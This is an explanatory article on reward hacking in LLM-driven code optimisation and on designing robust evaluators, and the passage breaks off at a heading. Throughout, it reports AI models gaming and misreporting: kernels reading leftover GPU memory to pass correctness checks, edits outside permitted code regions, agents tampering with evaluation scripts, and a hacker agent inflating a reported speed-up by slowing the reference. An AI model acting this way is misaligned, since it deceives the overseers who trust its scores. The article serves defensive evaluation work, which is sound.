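# Reward hacking and invalid outputs in LLM-driven code optimisation: what hard validity checks catch and what they miss

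## How a language model optimises code against an evaluator

A large language model can improve a working program when given an automatic way to score it, such as by running time or by the number of operations in a compiled circuit. The model proposes a change, a script runs and scores the changed program, and the better versions become the starting point for more changes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists better mathematical constructions, compiler heuristics and faster code for graphics processors (GPUs) among the results of this method. Apart from the task description, only the script steers the search, so an incorrect program can be selected if the script gives it a good score.

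The *generator* is the language model, or an agent built on one, that proposes new versions of the program, called *candidates*. A candidate's *artifact* is what it produces when it runs. For example, a candidate compiler produces a compiled circuit. In some tasks, such as writing GPU code, the candidate is itself the artifact. The *evaluator* is the fixed program that runs a candidate, checks it and scores it.

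### One turn of the loop

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. Before it starts, a programmer supplies instructions, a seed program and the evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Then the loop runs like this:

1. The system picks a parent from a database of programs it has already scored, usually one of the better ones. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on it, split the database into separate populations called islands. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), this keeps the search from settling too early on one idea.
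2. It builds a prompt for the generator. The prompt holds the task description, the parent's source code, and the scores of the parent and perhaps of other earlier programs. In AlphaEvolve, *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains, the model answers with passages to find in the parent and text to put in their place.
3. The evaluator compiles and runs the new candidate, within a time limit.
4. It applies the *validity check*, which decides whether the output is correct and obeys the rules. The check is *hard* if no performance gain can outweigh a failure.
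5. It computes a score. An invalid candidate may get a *penalty score*, a value that ranks it below the valid ones.
6. The system keeps the candidate or throws it away. AlphaEvolve returns only correct, high-ranking programs to the database. A report of what failed, the *validation feedback*, can go into the next prompt.

A run repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times, but it can still be cheap. The Japanese start-up Sakana AI used its ShinkaEvolve system to speed up Rust code that prepares puzzles for a logic solver. The 320 trials cost about $60 and made the solver about ten times as fast.

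Most trials do not lead to the winning program. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each on four such systems and traced every winner back to its seed. The median winner was six edits from its seed on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest tasks, and most of the remaining iterations went into branches that did not produce the winner. Good public scores also did not reliably predict results on the contests' private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's winner gained 1,606 rating points in private testing, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Such private tests are a *held-out workload*, meaning inputs or problem instances that the generator never sees and that nobody uses to guide the search.

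### Searching with a fixed model, or training the model

AlphaEvolve keeps the language model's weights fixed, so a run's progress is stored only in the database and the prompts built from it. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies OpenEvolve to a combinatorics problem, contrasts this with methods that adapt the model's weights to the problem.

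Autoresearch loops also use a fixed model but give it more freedom. A coding agent edits files, runs the experiment, and keeps the edit if the score improves. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) distinguishes such agents, which plan and use tools across a full code repository, from systems that use the model only as an optimiser. If the evaluator's files are in the same repository, the agent may be able to change them too.

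Reinforcement learning uses the evaluator's scores to change the model itself. The model writes many candidates, the evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make candidates like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Kevin* (2025) used this method for GPU code, where a machine can verify both parts of the reward, correctness and speed relative to a reference implementation. *ThetaEvolve* combines reinforcement learning with search by training the model during an AlphaEvolve-style search.

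The difference affects how an exploit can be removed. In a search with a fixed model, the exploit is in the database, and deleting the programs that use it, along with their descendants, removes it. After reinforcement learning, the exploit may be in the model's weights, in which case it can reappear on tasks where nobody has seen it before.

### Two senses of "does not compile"

Code does not compile when the compiler stops with an error. In an optimisation loop this is only a nuisance, because there is no program to run and so no performance to score. It happens often. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the part of the LLVM compiler that decides when to replace a function call with the function's own code. When the language model wrote the whole decision rule, more than 65% of the samples were invalid. That fell to 13% when the model wrote a template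 and a separate tuning program set the numerical constants.

An *invalid compilation* can also be compiled output that breaks a rule of the target machine or does not do what the source program specifies, even though the compiler ran without reporting an error. For example, a quantum compiler turns an abstract circuit into a schedule of operations for a particular machine. A faulty candidate compiler might schedule two operations on one qubit at the same time, or omit an operation, and still print a normal-looking schedule with a low total time. The evaluator therefore has to check for such faults. One way is *replay*, which executes the schedule step by step in an independent model of the machine to check that the machine allows every step and that the schedule carries out the whole circuit.

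In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) released an archive of about 30,000 GPU kernels written by language models. A kernel is a small low-level program that does one piece of a GPU's arithmetic. In the two easier of the archive's three difficulty levels, they counted 10,885 incorrect kernels. Of these, 7,412 failed with an error during compilation or evaluation, and 3,473 ran to the end but returned wrong numbers. About a third of the known failures therefore gave no error message, and the count leaves out any wrong kernels that passed the check.

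Chen and colleagues could rule out wrong output by design because existing LLVM code checks whether a replacement is legal before it calls the evolved rule. Any rule that builds therefore yields a correct program, even if its choices are poor. GPU kernels have no such safeguard, because the model is optimising the code that computes the answer.

### Why selection favours missing work

A program usually scores better when it leaves out work. A kernel that skips a step runs faster, and a circuit with a missing gate is shorter, so faulty candidates that pass the check tend to rank near the top.

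A validity check that is right about 99% of candidates can still accept a wrong winner in nearly every run. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is wrong, passes the check, and outscores every correct candidate. In a run of 320 trials, the chance that at least one such candidate appears is 1 − 0.99³²⁰, or about 96%. Because the run returns its highest-scoring candidate, it would then return a wrong one.

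That sum treats the trials as independent, but later candidates build on earlier ones. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), three GPT models optimised 59 GPU tasks with 40 attempts at each, and a later review filtered out the attempts in which a model had cheated. Once a model had found a shortcut in one attempt, later attempts tended to reuse it. All three models produced kernels that skipped a required step, such as adding a bias term. For the strongest model, GPT-5.2, in its worst-affected configuration, the average speed-up over the standard implementation was 2.85 times after the review and would have been 5.34 times without it.

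The model need not intend any of this. A kernel may omit a step because the model misread the task or inferred that nobody would check. The kernel gets the same score in both cases, and selection is based on that score.

### Four terms for what goes wrong

A *silent failure* is a wrong output that raises no error and that the evaluator scores as correct. Wafer, a company that evaluates model-written kernels, describes an example that looks like an ordinary bug, in which a kernel overflowed the GPU's shared memory and read whatever data was at the address.

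*Reward hacking* means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes it as an easily measured proxy improving while the true objective stays the same or gets worse. For example, a program might recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. Reward hacking overlaps with silent failure, but the two are different. A kernel that is silently wrong may also be slow, and so gain little reward. A kernel can also hack the reward with entirely correct output, as the softmax example below shows.

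Reward hacking comes in two kinds, which need different fixes. In *metric tampering*, the evaluator outputs a false number. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which coding agents can edit the files used to test their code, so an agent can make a program pass tests it would otherwise fail. Similarly, a GPU kernel can get a falsely low runtime by doing its work where the timer does not measure it.

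In *specification gaming*, the measurement is accurate, but the stated objective leaves out something its author wanted. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The task was a chain of operations that began with a three-dimensional convolution, which is slow to compute, and later applied the softmax function to a single value. Softmax divides the exponential of each value by the sum of all the exponentials. With one value x, that gives eˣ/eˣ = 1 whatever x is, so the convolution has no effect on the answer. The model wrote a kernel that hard-codes the constant result and runs 123 times faster than the original. Its source code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result. The output is correct for every input and the measured time is real, but the task was meant to produce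 a faster convolution.

Guarding the evaluator's files and memory helps against metric tampering but does nothing about the softmax kernel, which requires a change to the task. NIST, the US standards agency, calls for both kinds of fix, saying that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion by the model.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI publicly encountered both kinds with the AI CUDA Engineer, the system behind the kernel archive, which it presented on 20 February 2025. The system rewrites operations from PyTorch, a standard neural network library, as kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming platform, then makes them faster with an evolutionary loop. The company ran it on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 such operations. In each round, several language models together wrote four new kernels, with up to five earlier ones in the prompt as examples, sorted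 from slowest to fastest. Only kernels that the evaluator judged correct could serve as examples, so a cheating kernel that got past it would return to the language models as an example of good work.

The project page of Lange and colleagues advertised speed-ups of up to 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for the multiplication of lower triangular matrices. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. But Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported the company's claim of much larger speed-ups, 10 to 100 times for common operations.

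After Sakana published the kernels, a Twitter user, @main_horse, ran them. @main_horse found that the system had in effect "marked its own homework", as the newsletter Import AI (2025) put it, by finding a way around the correctness check.

Sakana called the flaw a memory exploit. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later described a pattern that fits. The evaluator runs the PyTorch reference, which leaves the correct answer in GPU memory. The candidate then allocates memory for its own output and receives the same block, with the old contents still in it. The candidate computes nothing, but the evaluator finds the correct answer in the block and records a correct kernel with almost no running time.

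Two earlier cases had given warning of the problem. Six days before the launch, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reported that METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, had manually removed one of its own results because it was far too fast. METR believed the kernel had obtained the reference's answer from reused memory. Sakana had also discarded early results that reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, according to the part of Halfacree's article written before the flaw came out, so it had evidently caught one form of the problem but missed another.

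In a statement issued by 24 February, which Halfacree quotes, the company conceded that the exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases" and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said that it had strengthened the evaluator, and promised a revised paper. An amended copy of the original paper uses the milder phrase "a small percentage of cases". According to Techmeme's digest of a Nikkei Asia report, David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, said the system had cheated to reach the hundredfold figure and that preliminary results pointed to a gain nearer 10% to 100%.

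The revised paper, which prints the softmax kernel, appeared in September 2025 under a new title. Lange and colleagues ran an updated version of their system, with newer language models, on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the more than 80 tasks they considered contaminated, most of them because the baseline PyTorch code was wasteful. This casts doubt on a claim that survived the first round of corrections. The amended February paper still presents diagonal matrix multiplication as a success, with a speed-up of 50 times or more, but the September paper prints a 51-fold kernel for the same operation as an example of exploitation. That label is perhaps harsh, since the kernel gives the right product and avoids unnecessary work, but the speed-up reflects the wasteful baseline more than skill in writing GPU code.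 The September paper's new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states, whereas KernelBench used a single configuration.

In March 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* re-examined the original archive, which is still public. For each of its 59 tasks, a language model reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel. If it found cheating, or only calls to PyTorch's own library, it moved on to the next fastest. It reviewed 450 candidates and accepted a kernel for 52 of the tasks. By Sakana's own timings, those 52 kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch.

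## Building the evaluator and freezing it before the search

Sakana AI strengthened its evaluator only after an outsider had found the flaw, when the speed-ups were already public. The safer order is to test the evaluator before any candidate exists and then stop changing it. Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, made this a fixed procedure and applied it to three quantum compilation problems:

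- Fermion-to-qubit encoding represents particles such as electrons on qubits. The simulated system's energy formula, its Hamiltonian, is a sum of terms, and the cost counts how many qubits each term acts on.
- Hamiltonian layout moves qubits around a grid until every pair that has to interact has been adjacent. The cost is the number of swaps.
- Unitary synthesis builds a circuit for a given transformation. The cost is the number of CNOT gates, which act on two qubits at once.

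In each case a coding agent wrote the evaluator in dialogue with one of the authors. Other agents then competed to lower the cost.

### Writing down the problem

The agent first checks that the problem suits the method. The problem must come in a range of sizes, and a program must be able to decide exactly whether a solution is valid. A solution's quality must be separate from its validity, and the same artifact must get the same score every time.

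Next, the agent writes a contract that defines an instance, an artifact and a submission. An instance is one fully specified problem. For the layout problem, an instance is a grid and a list of the qubit pairs that must interact, and the artifact is a starting position for every qubit, followed by layers of interactions and swaps. A submission is a program that takes any instance and returns an artifact.

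If the contract leaves something open, the search can settle on whichever reading scores best. The encoding contract therefore rules out spare qubits, since a candidate could otherwise improve its score by using more qubits. The version with spare qubits is a separate challenge.

The contract asks for a program rather than a finished circuit, partly because the evaluator can run a program at sizes nobody tuned it for, which exposes one that only looks up stored answers. This check doesn't work when there are no further instances to try. The synthesis challenge had one target per size in each of its two families, and its best submission stores a ready-made circuit for each target.

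The researcher approves the contract before the agent builds the evaluator.

### Separating validity from cost

The evaluator has two parts. A verifier decides whether an artifact is valid, and a scorer scores only the valid ones, so an invalid artifact cannot win. If breaking a rule only incurs a penalty in the score, the search may favour artifacts that break it because they gain more than they lose. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, lists this risk.

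Crichigno and Flammia report on three verifiers, all of them exact. The encoding verifier checks an algebraic condition on every pair of operators, the layout verifier replays the schedule, and the synthesis verifier checks the circuit on every basis state (256 for eight qubits). Approximate checks are easier to exploit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found loopholes where a verifier checked only a discrete version of a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere.

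The scorer also reports each metric separately, because with a weighted sum the search can improve its score by making one metric better and another worse. In the encoding challenge, lowering the total weight of all terms conflicts with lowering the weight of the heaviest term, and no submission holds both records.

### Testing the evaluator on known answers

The evaluator then has to pass three tests in order. Any failure sends the agent back to fix it.

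1. It must give the right answer on a case that someone has solved by hand.
2. It must reject a set of deliberately broken artifacts, each with a diagnosis of the specific fault. Without the diagnosis, an artifact might fail for an unrelated reason, such as bad formatting, while the check it was supposed to test does not work.
3. Where published results exist, it must reproduce them.

The second test caught the most dangerous defect. The synthesis problem asks for a circuit that gives each input bit string a specified phase and maps it to a specified output string. Suppose the phase depends on the parity of two bits, x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is 1 when the bits differ. The standard construction writes the parity onto the second qubit with a CNOT gate, applies a rotation to set the phase, and restores the qubit with another CNOT. If the last CNOT is left out, the phase is still right for every input,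 but the second qubit ends up holding x₁ ⊕ x₂ instead of x₂. The first draft of the verifier compared only the phases, so it would have passed a wrong circuit like this one, which uses one CNOT instead of two. A search that rewards fewer CNOTs would have ranked such circuits above the correct ones.

The third test exposed two errors in the encoding problem's Hamiltonian. One type of interaction contributed only one of its three terms, and the terms for particles hopping between sites lacked their imaginary parts. These omissions would have made every candidate's score incomplete.

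After the correction, the evaluator matched the published maximum weights for the standard Jordan–Wigner encoding on lattices up to 8 × 8. But its total weights were lower than the published ones at every size, so either the evaluator or the published table was wrong. An exhaustive search of all 362,880 orderings of the nine sites on the smallest lattice gave a minimum of 201, where the table has 237. (This assumes that both totals count the same terms, which the matching maximum weights support.) An agent told only to reproduce the table might have adjusted the scorer until it printed 237, which is why somebody has to find out why a reproduction failed before changing anything.

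The agent also found that the instance generator for the synthesis problem looped forever at two qubits. At three qubits, the generator produced a target without the bit-scrambling step that distinguishes the harder family of targets from the easier one.

For the layout problem, the system used exhaustive search to find the lowest possible cost for some small instances. Any artifact that passed the verifier with a lower cost would reveal a bug in the verifier. The system also found that a simple greedy rule beat the published reference on every instance, so the winning submission's 73% saving against that reference on the largest grid is less impressive than it sounds.

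Crudely broken outputs are an easy test for a verifier. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a verifier rejected every conspicuous error in a first audit, so a second audit used near misses. The verifier rejected all 2,940 outputs in which a single value deep in the data had changed. It accepted numerical errors of up to 0.99 times the allowed tolerance and rejected those of 1.01 times or more.

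The verifier's tests also need to be checked. Mutation testing does this by altering the verifier and seeing whether any test result changes. If someone deletes a check and every result stays the same, no test covers that check. *VerifierBench* (2026) applies mutation testing to 222 tasks. Its 1,410 alterations removed a check, made it accept everything, or changed how the verifier handled test results, and the tests detected all of them. Crichigno and Flammia also used mutation testing on their own tests.

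### Freezing the files

Once the researcher signs off, the system computes a SHA-256 hash of the frozen files, a short string that changes if a single byte changes. It stores every score under the hash of the evaluator that produced it. If the files change, all stored scores become invalid and the system rescores every registered submission. A deterministic generator produces the instances, so the rescoring uses the same ones.

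Freezing the evaluator makes scores comparable across agents and over time. It also prevents people from loosening a test when a promising result fails it, a common temptation in ordinary software work.

The three challenges accepted 19 agent submissions between August and October 2026, and Crichigno and Flammia report that none exploited a flaw in an evaluator. This is modest evidence, since 15 of the 19 went to the encoding challenge and only one to synthesis. The system also keeps no record of rejected submissions, so nobody can tell how many attempts the evaluators stopped.

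### Isolating the evaluator from the candidate

A fingerprint shows whether a file has changed, but the evaluator still has to run code written by a language model. Crichigno and Flammia treat that code as untrusted. Each submission runs in a sandbox without network access, so it cannot fetch answers, and it can access only a read-only copy of the evaluator. It is limited to 30 seconds, one processor and 512 MB of memory per instance. Crichigno and Flammia acknowledge that the sandbox does not protect against side channels or flaws in the container software.

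In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the effect of this kind of separation. Their agents had to improve machine-learning models in a workspace that also contained the evaluation script. In half the episodes, the agents changed how the script computed or reported the score. When the system ignored the workspace copy and scored with a clean one stored outside, no such edit succeeded, but the median run took about 25–31% longer.

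The clean copy did not protect the held-out test data. A scripted attacker that read this data during training still succeeded every time until the system also denied access to the files. The experiment used two small, older models on three tasks, so the 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents. But the two defences cover different attacks regardless of the model.

*Evo-Bench* (2026) combines both defences. A language model improves the prompts and tools around another agent, and may read expected answers as it does so. The agent under test gets an unchangeable snapshot of those tools, a task description without answers or scoring fields, and a fresh workspace. Held-out evaluation starts only after the final version is frozen, and its results are never returned to the model.

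An evaluator can also let the model edit everything and then overwrite the parts that must stay fixed. In *Progress over Points* (2025), candidates are programs that train a language model. At run time, the evaluator inserts its own training data, validation data and loss function, whatever the candidate's code contains.

### Enforcing the editable region

The model is often allowed to change only part of a program, which AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve mark with EVOLVE-BLOCK comments in the source code. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that in OpenEvolve these comments may not protect any of the code outside the marked part.

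They were evolving an eviction policy, a rule for shrinking a language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read. The policy scores the tokens and returns a list of those to keep. In the final test it had to discard 88% of them.

Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on RULER, a benchmark of long prompts, against 95.7 with no compression at all. These scores looked too good, and an inspection of the tokens showed that both policies kept every one. The original code reordered the token positions so that the best k came last, then cut the list to those k. A mutation had removed the cutting step. The evaluator did not count the positions it received, so it gave high scores to policies that compressed nothing. With the step restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 of the paper's best policy.

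The evaluator now requires exactly the budgeted number of positions, all different and all in range. It marks any other output as invalid, whereas before such output could have earned a high score. The rule is looser for policies that keep whole blocks of tokens. For these policies, the block selector determines how many tokens are kept, so the check depends on the selector's code being correct.

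The other exploit changed code that the model was not supposed to touch. In a run of 1,500 iterations, the best program at iteration 1073 was legitimate and scored 90.7. At iteration 1264, a new program took the lead with 95.6. The model had rewritten the function that selects tokens, which lay outside the markers, and had again dropped the cut. The search kept this program and discarded the legitimate one.

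Poudel and colleagues traced the failure to two gaps in OpenEvolve. Its default prompt did not mention the markers, and the tool that applied the model's edits did not reject changes outside them. They recommend fixing both. The fix to the tool matters more, because the model can ignore a prompt. Counting the returned positions would have stopped both exploits, whichever part of the code the model had edited.

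*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports more and subtler reward hacking when the model may rewrite a whole file than when it submits small edits. In one task, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit, and the program then caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In another, a program for copying data between cloud regions cut its cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. The paper recommends small edits because code outside the markers would then be unchangeable. This is otherwise good advice, but in OpenEvolve, as Poudel and colleagues used it, code outside the markers could still be changed.

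Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve users to verify that the code outside the markers is unchanged, by comparing either the text or the parsed program. It also advises keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see. Crichigno and Flammia, however, let their agents read the evaluator.

*Efficient LLM-Generated Shuttling Compilers for Complex Trapped-Ion Architectures* (Kreppel, Salkhordeh and colleagues, 2026) would benefit from the same precaution. In this work, a model writes compilers that plan how a quantum computer moves its ions. The model is not allowed to change the function that validates the schedules, but that function is in the same file as the code it edits, and its tools can edit any part of the file. Running the validator from a separate copy would guarantee that these edits could not affect validation, and would take almost no extra work.

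### Attacking the verifier on purpose

Deliberately broken artifacts test only the faults that their author thought of. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used language models to look for other faults. They first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Three frontier models received the task descriptions, but not the verifiers' code, and had to pass without solving the task. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent passed by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

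The paper then introduces a three-agent loop to repair such verifiers. In each round, a hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer patches the verifier to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task legitimately, and if the patched verifier rejects its solution, the system undoes the patch. The loop ends when the hacker fails or the rounds run out. The hacker may read the verifier's source. Tasks that use the same evaluation code share patches through a common pool.

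With access to the evaluator's source code, the hacker found attacks that blind attempts missed. On KernelBench, it saw that the evaluator computes speed-up as the reference's running time divided by the candidate's. It then found the reference program in memory and slowed it with useless multiplications, producing a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 blind attempts on that task found this attack.

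The resulting patches deal mainly with metric tampering. The hardened KernelBench verifier runs the reference and the candidate in separate processes, saves clean copies of built-in functions before it loads the candidate, synchronises the GPU before reading the timer, and uses unpredictable random seeds. Zhong and colleagues then tested the hardened verifiers with a stronger model than the one in the loop:

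| Attacks that succeeded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, using published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, without hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, using published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, without hints | 39% | 17% |

The zero success rates for attacks on KernelBench may have missed smaller false gains, because an attack counted as a success only if the reported speed-up reached 12 times. The loop's final verifier also rejected every legitimate solution in the test. To save time, the loop had used a fixed reference solution instead of the solver agent. That reference never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, so the loop did not detect when patches blocked the function. Acceptance returned to 98% for one model's solutions and 92% for another's only after an extra repair step that gave the fixer the legitimate solutions that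 had failed.

On Terminal Bench, which did have a solver agent, the share of legitimate attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. Patching the verifier cannot fix some of its tasks. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Patches that harden a verifier can introduce new faults, so the hardening loop fits best before sign-off, with the known-answer tests run again afterwards.

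### When the frozen evaluator is wrong

Freezing the evaluator also preserves any mistakes the tests missed. After freezing, the verifier in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* gave a different verdict from the expected one on 9 of 1,200 audit cases. Six of these were valid surface models that it rejected because they divided the same shape into different pieces.

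In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), an agent writes the verifier, the system runs it on at least four cases with known outcomes, and another agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts. In one of three fully automatic runs, the score ranked worse solutions higher, and none of the checks caught it. The checks mainly test whether the verifier accepts the right solutions and computes the right values. Scoring two valid solutions, one known to be better, and checking that the better one ranks higher would catch this error.

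A locked evaluator can also give contest participants a fixed weakness to exploit. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public competition to shrink a quantum circuit used in breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Over about eight weeks, more than a hundred participants produced over four hundred accepted improvements under fixed scoring rules. Crichigno and Flammia cite the contest as a case of reward hacking because some circuits were only approximately correct and were tuned to the test inputs.

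EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents compete on open mathematical problems, follows the opposite policy. Its operators update a verifier when agents expose an edge case, according to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts such refinement among the steps that raised the best known lower bound for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 593 to 604. The kissing number is the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. A valid arrangement in 11 dimensions can differ from an invalid one by less than a computer's normal rounding error, so the verifier calculates with 30 to 80 digits.

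The two policies are closer than they seem, because Crichigno and Flammia's version of freezing still allows corrections. Each correction is visible and laborious, since every old score must be discarded. If the verifier accepted something wrong, rescoring usually fixes the problem by removing the bad submission and any later ones that inherited its flaw, though the effort spent on them is lost. Rescoring cannot help if the verifier was too strict, because their system keeps no rejected submissions, including the valid ones. Storing rejected candidates with the reason for each rejection would make that kind of mistake reversible too.

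## Replaying compiled output and rejecting rule violations

Crichigno and Flammia's layout verifier replays each schedule in a simple model of the machine, which records where each qubit sits on the grid and which interactions have already happened. Each layer of a schedule lists some interactions and then some SWAPs, operations that exchange two neighbouring qubits. The verifier goes through the schedule like this:

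1. It checks that the starting placement is a bijection, meaning that every qubit has one site and every site has one qubit.
2. In each layer, it checks that every interaction is well formed and that its two qubits are adjacent at that moment.
3. It checks that the layer's SWAPs lie on edges of the grid and that no qubit takes part in two of them. Then it moves the qubits.
4. At the end, it checks that the schedule has applied every required interaction exactly once.

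If any check fails, the schedule gets no score. Otherwise the scorer counts the SWAPs itself, and a schedule has no field for a candidate's own count. The scorer also reports circuit depth, the number of successive time steps. It computes depth from the operations rather than the layers, so regrouping the same operations does not change the result.

### A three-qubit example

Qubits a, b and c sit in that order on a line, and each pair must interact. Only ab and bc are adjacent, so at least one SWAP is necessary. One is enough, because exchanging b and c after ab and bc have interacted gives the order a, c, b, which makes a and c neighbours.

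| Schedule | SWAPs | Result of replay |
|---|---|---|
| ab, bc, exchange b and c, ac | 1 | Valid |
| ab, bc, ac | 0 | Rejected at ac, because a and c are two sites apart |
| ab, bc | 0 | Rejected at the end, because ac is missing |
| ab, bc, ab | 0 | Rejected at the end, because ab happened twice and ac never did |

A scorer that used only the number of SWAPs would rank all three invalid schedules above the valid one. The schedule that leaves out ac breaks no rule while it runs, so only the final check can catch it. That check has to identify each interaction, not just count them, because the last schedule contains the right number of interactions, three.

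The rules on placement and SWAPs matter more on a larger grid. A single SWAP between opposite corners could replace a long chain of legal ones, and a qubit placed on two sites at once would have up to eight neighbours instead of four.

### What the layout result is worth

The largest instances in the layout challenge have 64 qubits on an 8 × 8 grid. The probability that a given pair of qubits must interact is 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the instance. The reference method is a swap network, a fixed routine that brings every pair together once, whether or not they need to interact, and always uses 2,016 SWAPs. The best submission averages 552.4 SWAPs, or 73% fewer.

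Crichigno and Flammia warn that the swap network is a weak reference. It ignores which pairs have to interact, so any method that uses the list can make most of the saving. The first submission already averaged 561.7 SWAPs. The winning schedules are also deeper than the swap network's, and the challenge did not penalise depth.

A lower bound on the number of SWAPs gives a better idea of how good the schedules are. A SWAP moves two qubits, and each gains at most three new neighbours, so one SWAP makes at most six new pairs adjacent. The starting placement makes up to 112 pairs adjacent before any SWAPs, because an 8 × 8 grid has 112 edges. A schedule with m interactions therefore needs at least (m − 112)/6 SWAPs, which averages 149.2 over the nine instances. The best submission uses 3.7 times as many, and nobody knows how much of that gap a better method could close. The submission reaches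 the optimum on three 3 × 3 instances small enough for exhaustive search.

Replay verifies each schedule, but it does not show which program is better at producing them. The programs are randomised searches with a time limit, so their results vary from run to run. When Crichigno and Flammia ran the record-holding program again on the same nine instances, it averaged 560.6 SWAPs, almost the same as the first submission's registered score, so the record-holder's lead at this size may be mostly luck.

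### The cost of replay and its dependence on the model

Replay takes little compute because it needs only a single pass through the schedule. On one of the densest 8 × 8 instances, the record schedule has 1,516 interactions and 716 SWAPs, or about 2,200 operations to check. Simulating the quantum state of 64 qubits would require tracking 2⁶⁴ numbers. The layout verifier can skip this simulation because validity depends only on which qubits meet, and the interactions may happen in any order. In an ordinary circuit the order often matters, so a replay would also have to check that each gate comes after the gates it depends on.

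Other machines need a more detailed model. Kreppel and colleagues had a language model write compilers for trapped-ion computers in which each segment of the trap holds at most two ions, and ions cannot rest in a junction. Ions can separate, merge or change order only at one special segment. Gates also run only there, and only when the segment holds exactly the ions they act on. Every schedule that Kreppel and colleagues report passed their fixed validator, and their largest benchmark circuit has about 294,000 gates. Each gate takes its own time step, so a schedule with fewer time steps than the circuit has gates must have left something out.

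A replay proves only that the schedule obeys the rules in the model. If the model omits a rule of the real machine, the search can produce a schedule that breaks that rule, and such a schedule may well score better. The model also assumes that each operation works correctly. The layout verifier confirms that two qubits were adjacent when they had to interact, but it does not check that the hardware's gate produces the right interaction.

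### Checks based on algebra

Some problems have an algebraic condition that is equivalent to correctness. In the encoding challenge, a candidate represents the particles' operators as Pauli strings, which assign one of the symbols I, X, Y or Z to each qubit. The encoding is valid if and only if every pair of strings anticommutes, meaning that the two strings have different symbols, neither of them I, at an odd number of positions. For example, XI and ZX anticommute because they differ in this way only at the first position, but XZ and ZX do not because they differ in this way at both.

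The verifier writes each string as a list of bits and tests every pair with a short sum modulo 2. The largest lattice has 225 sites and needs 450 strings, or 101,025 pairs. A computer can easily test that many pairs, but it could not simulate the quantum state of 225 qubits.

Fisher, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization*, use a similar condition when reducing the number of T gates in a circuit. On many error-corrected quantum computers, T gates take far more resources than the other common gates, called Clifford gates. Each T gate acts on a parity, the sum modulo 2 of some of the input bits. For every set of up to three qubits, the check records whether an odd or even number of these parities include all the qubits in the set. Two circuits with the same record can differ only in their Clifford gates, which the compiler has to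 restore separately. The largest circuit has 351 qubits, so its record has about 7.2 million entries.

Conditions like these scale well, but someone has to prove them equivalent to correctness, and each proof covers only one class of problem. Fisher and colleagues' condition, for example, applies to circuits, or parts of circuits, without Hadamard gates.

Exact methods also exist for some continuous quantities. Crichigno and Flammia list interval arithmetic, which can bound a function over a whole range. A verifier could use it to check that a function is positive everywhere, not just at sample points. AlphaEvolve has exploited the kind of gap that checking only sample points leaves.

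### Trying every input

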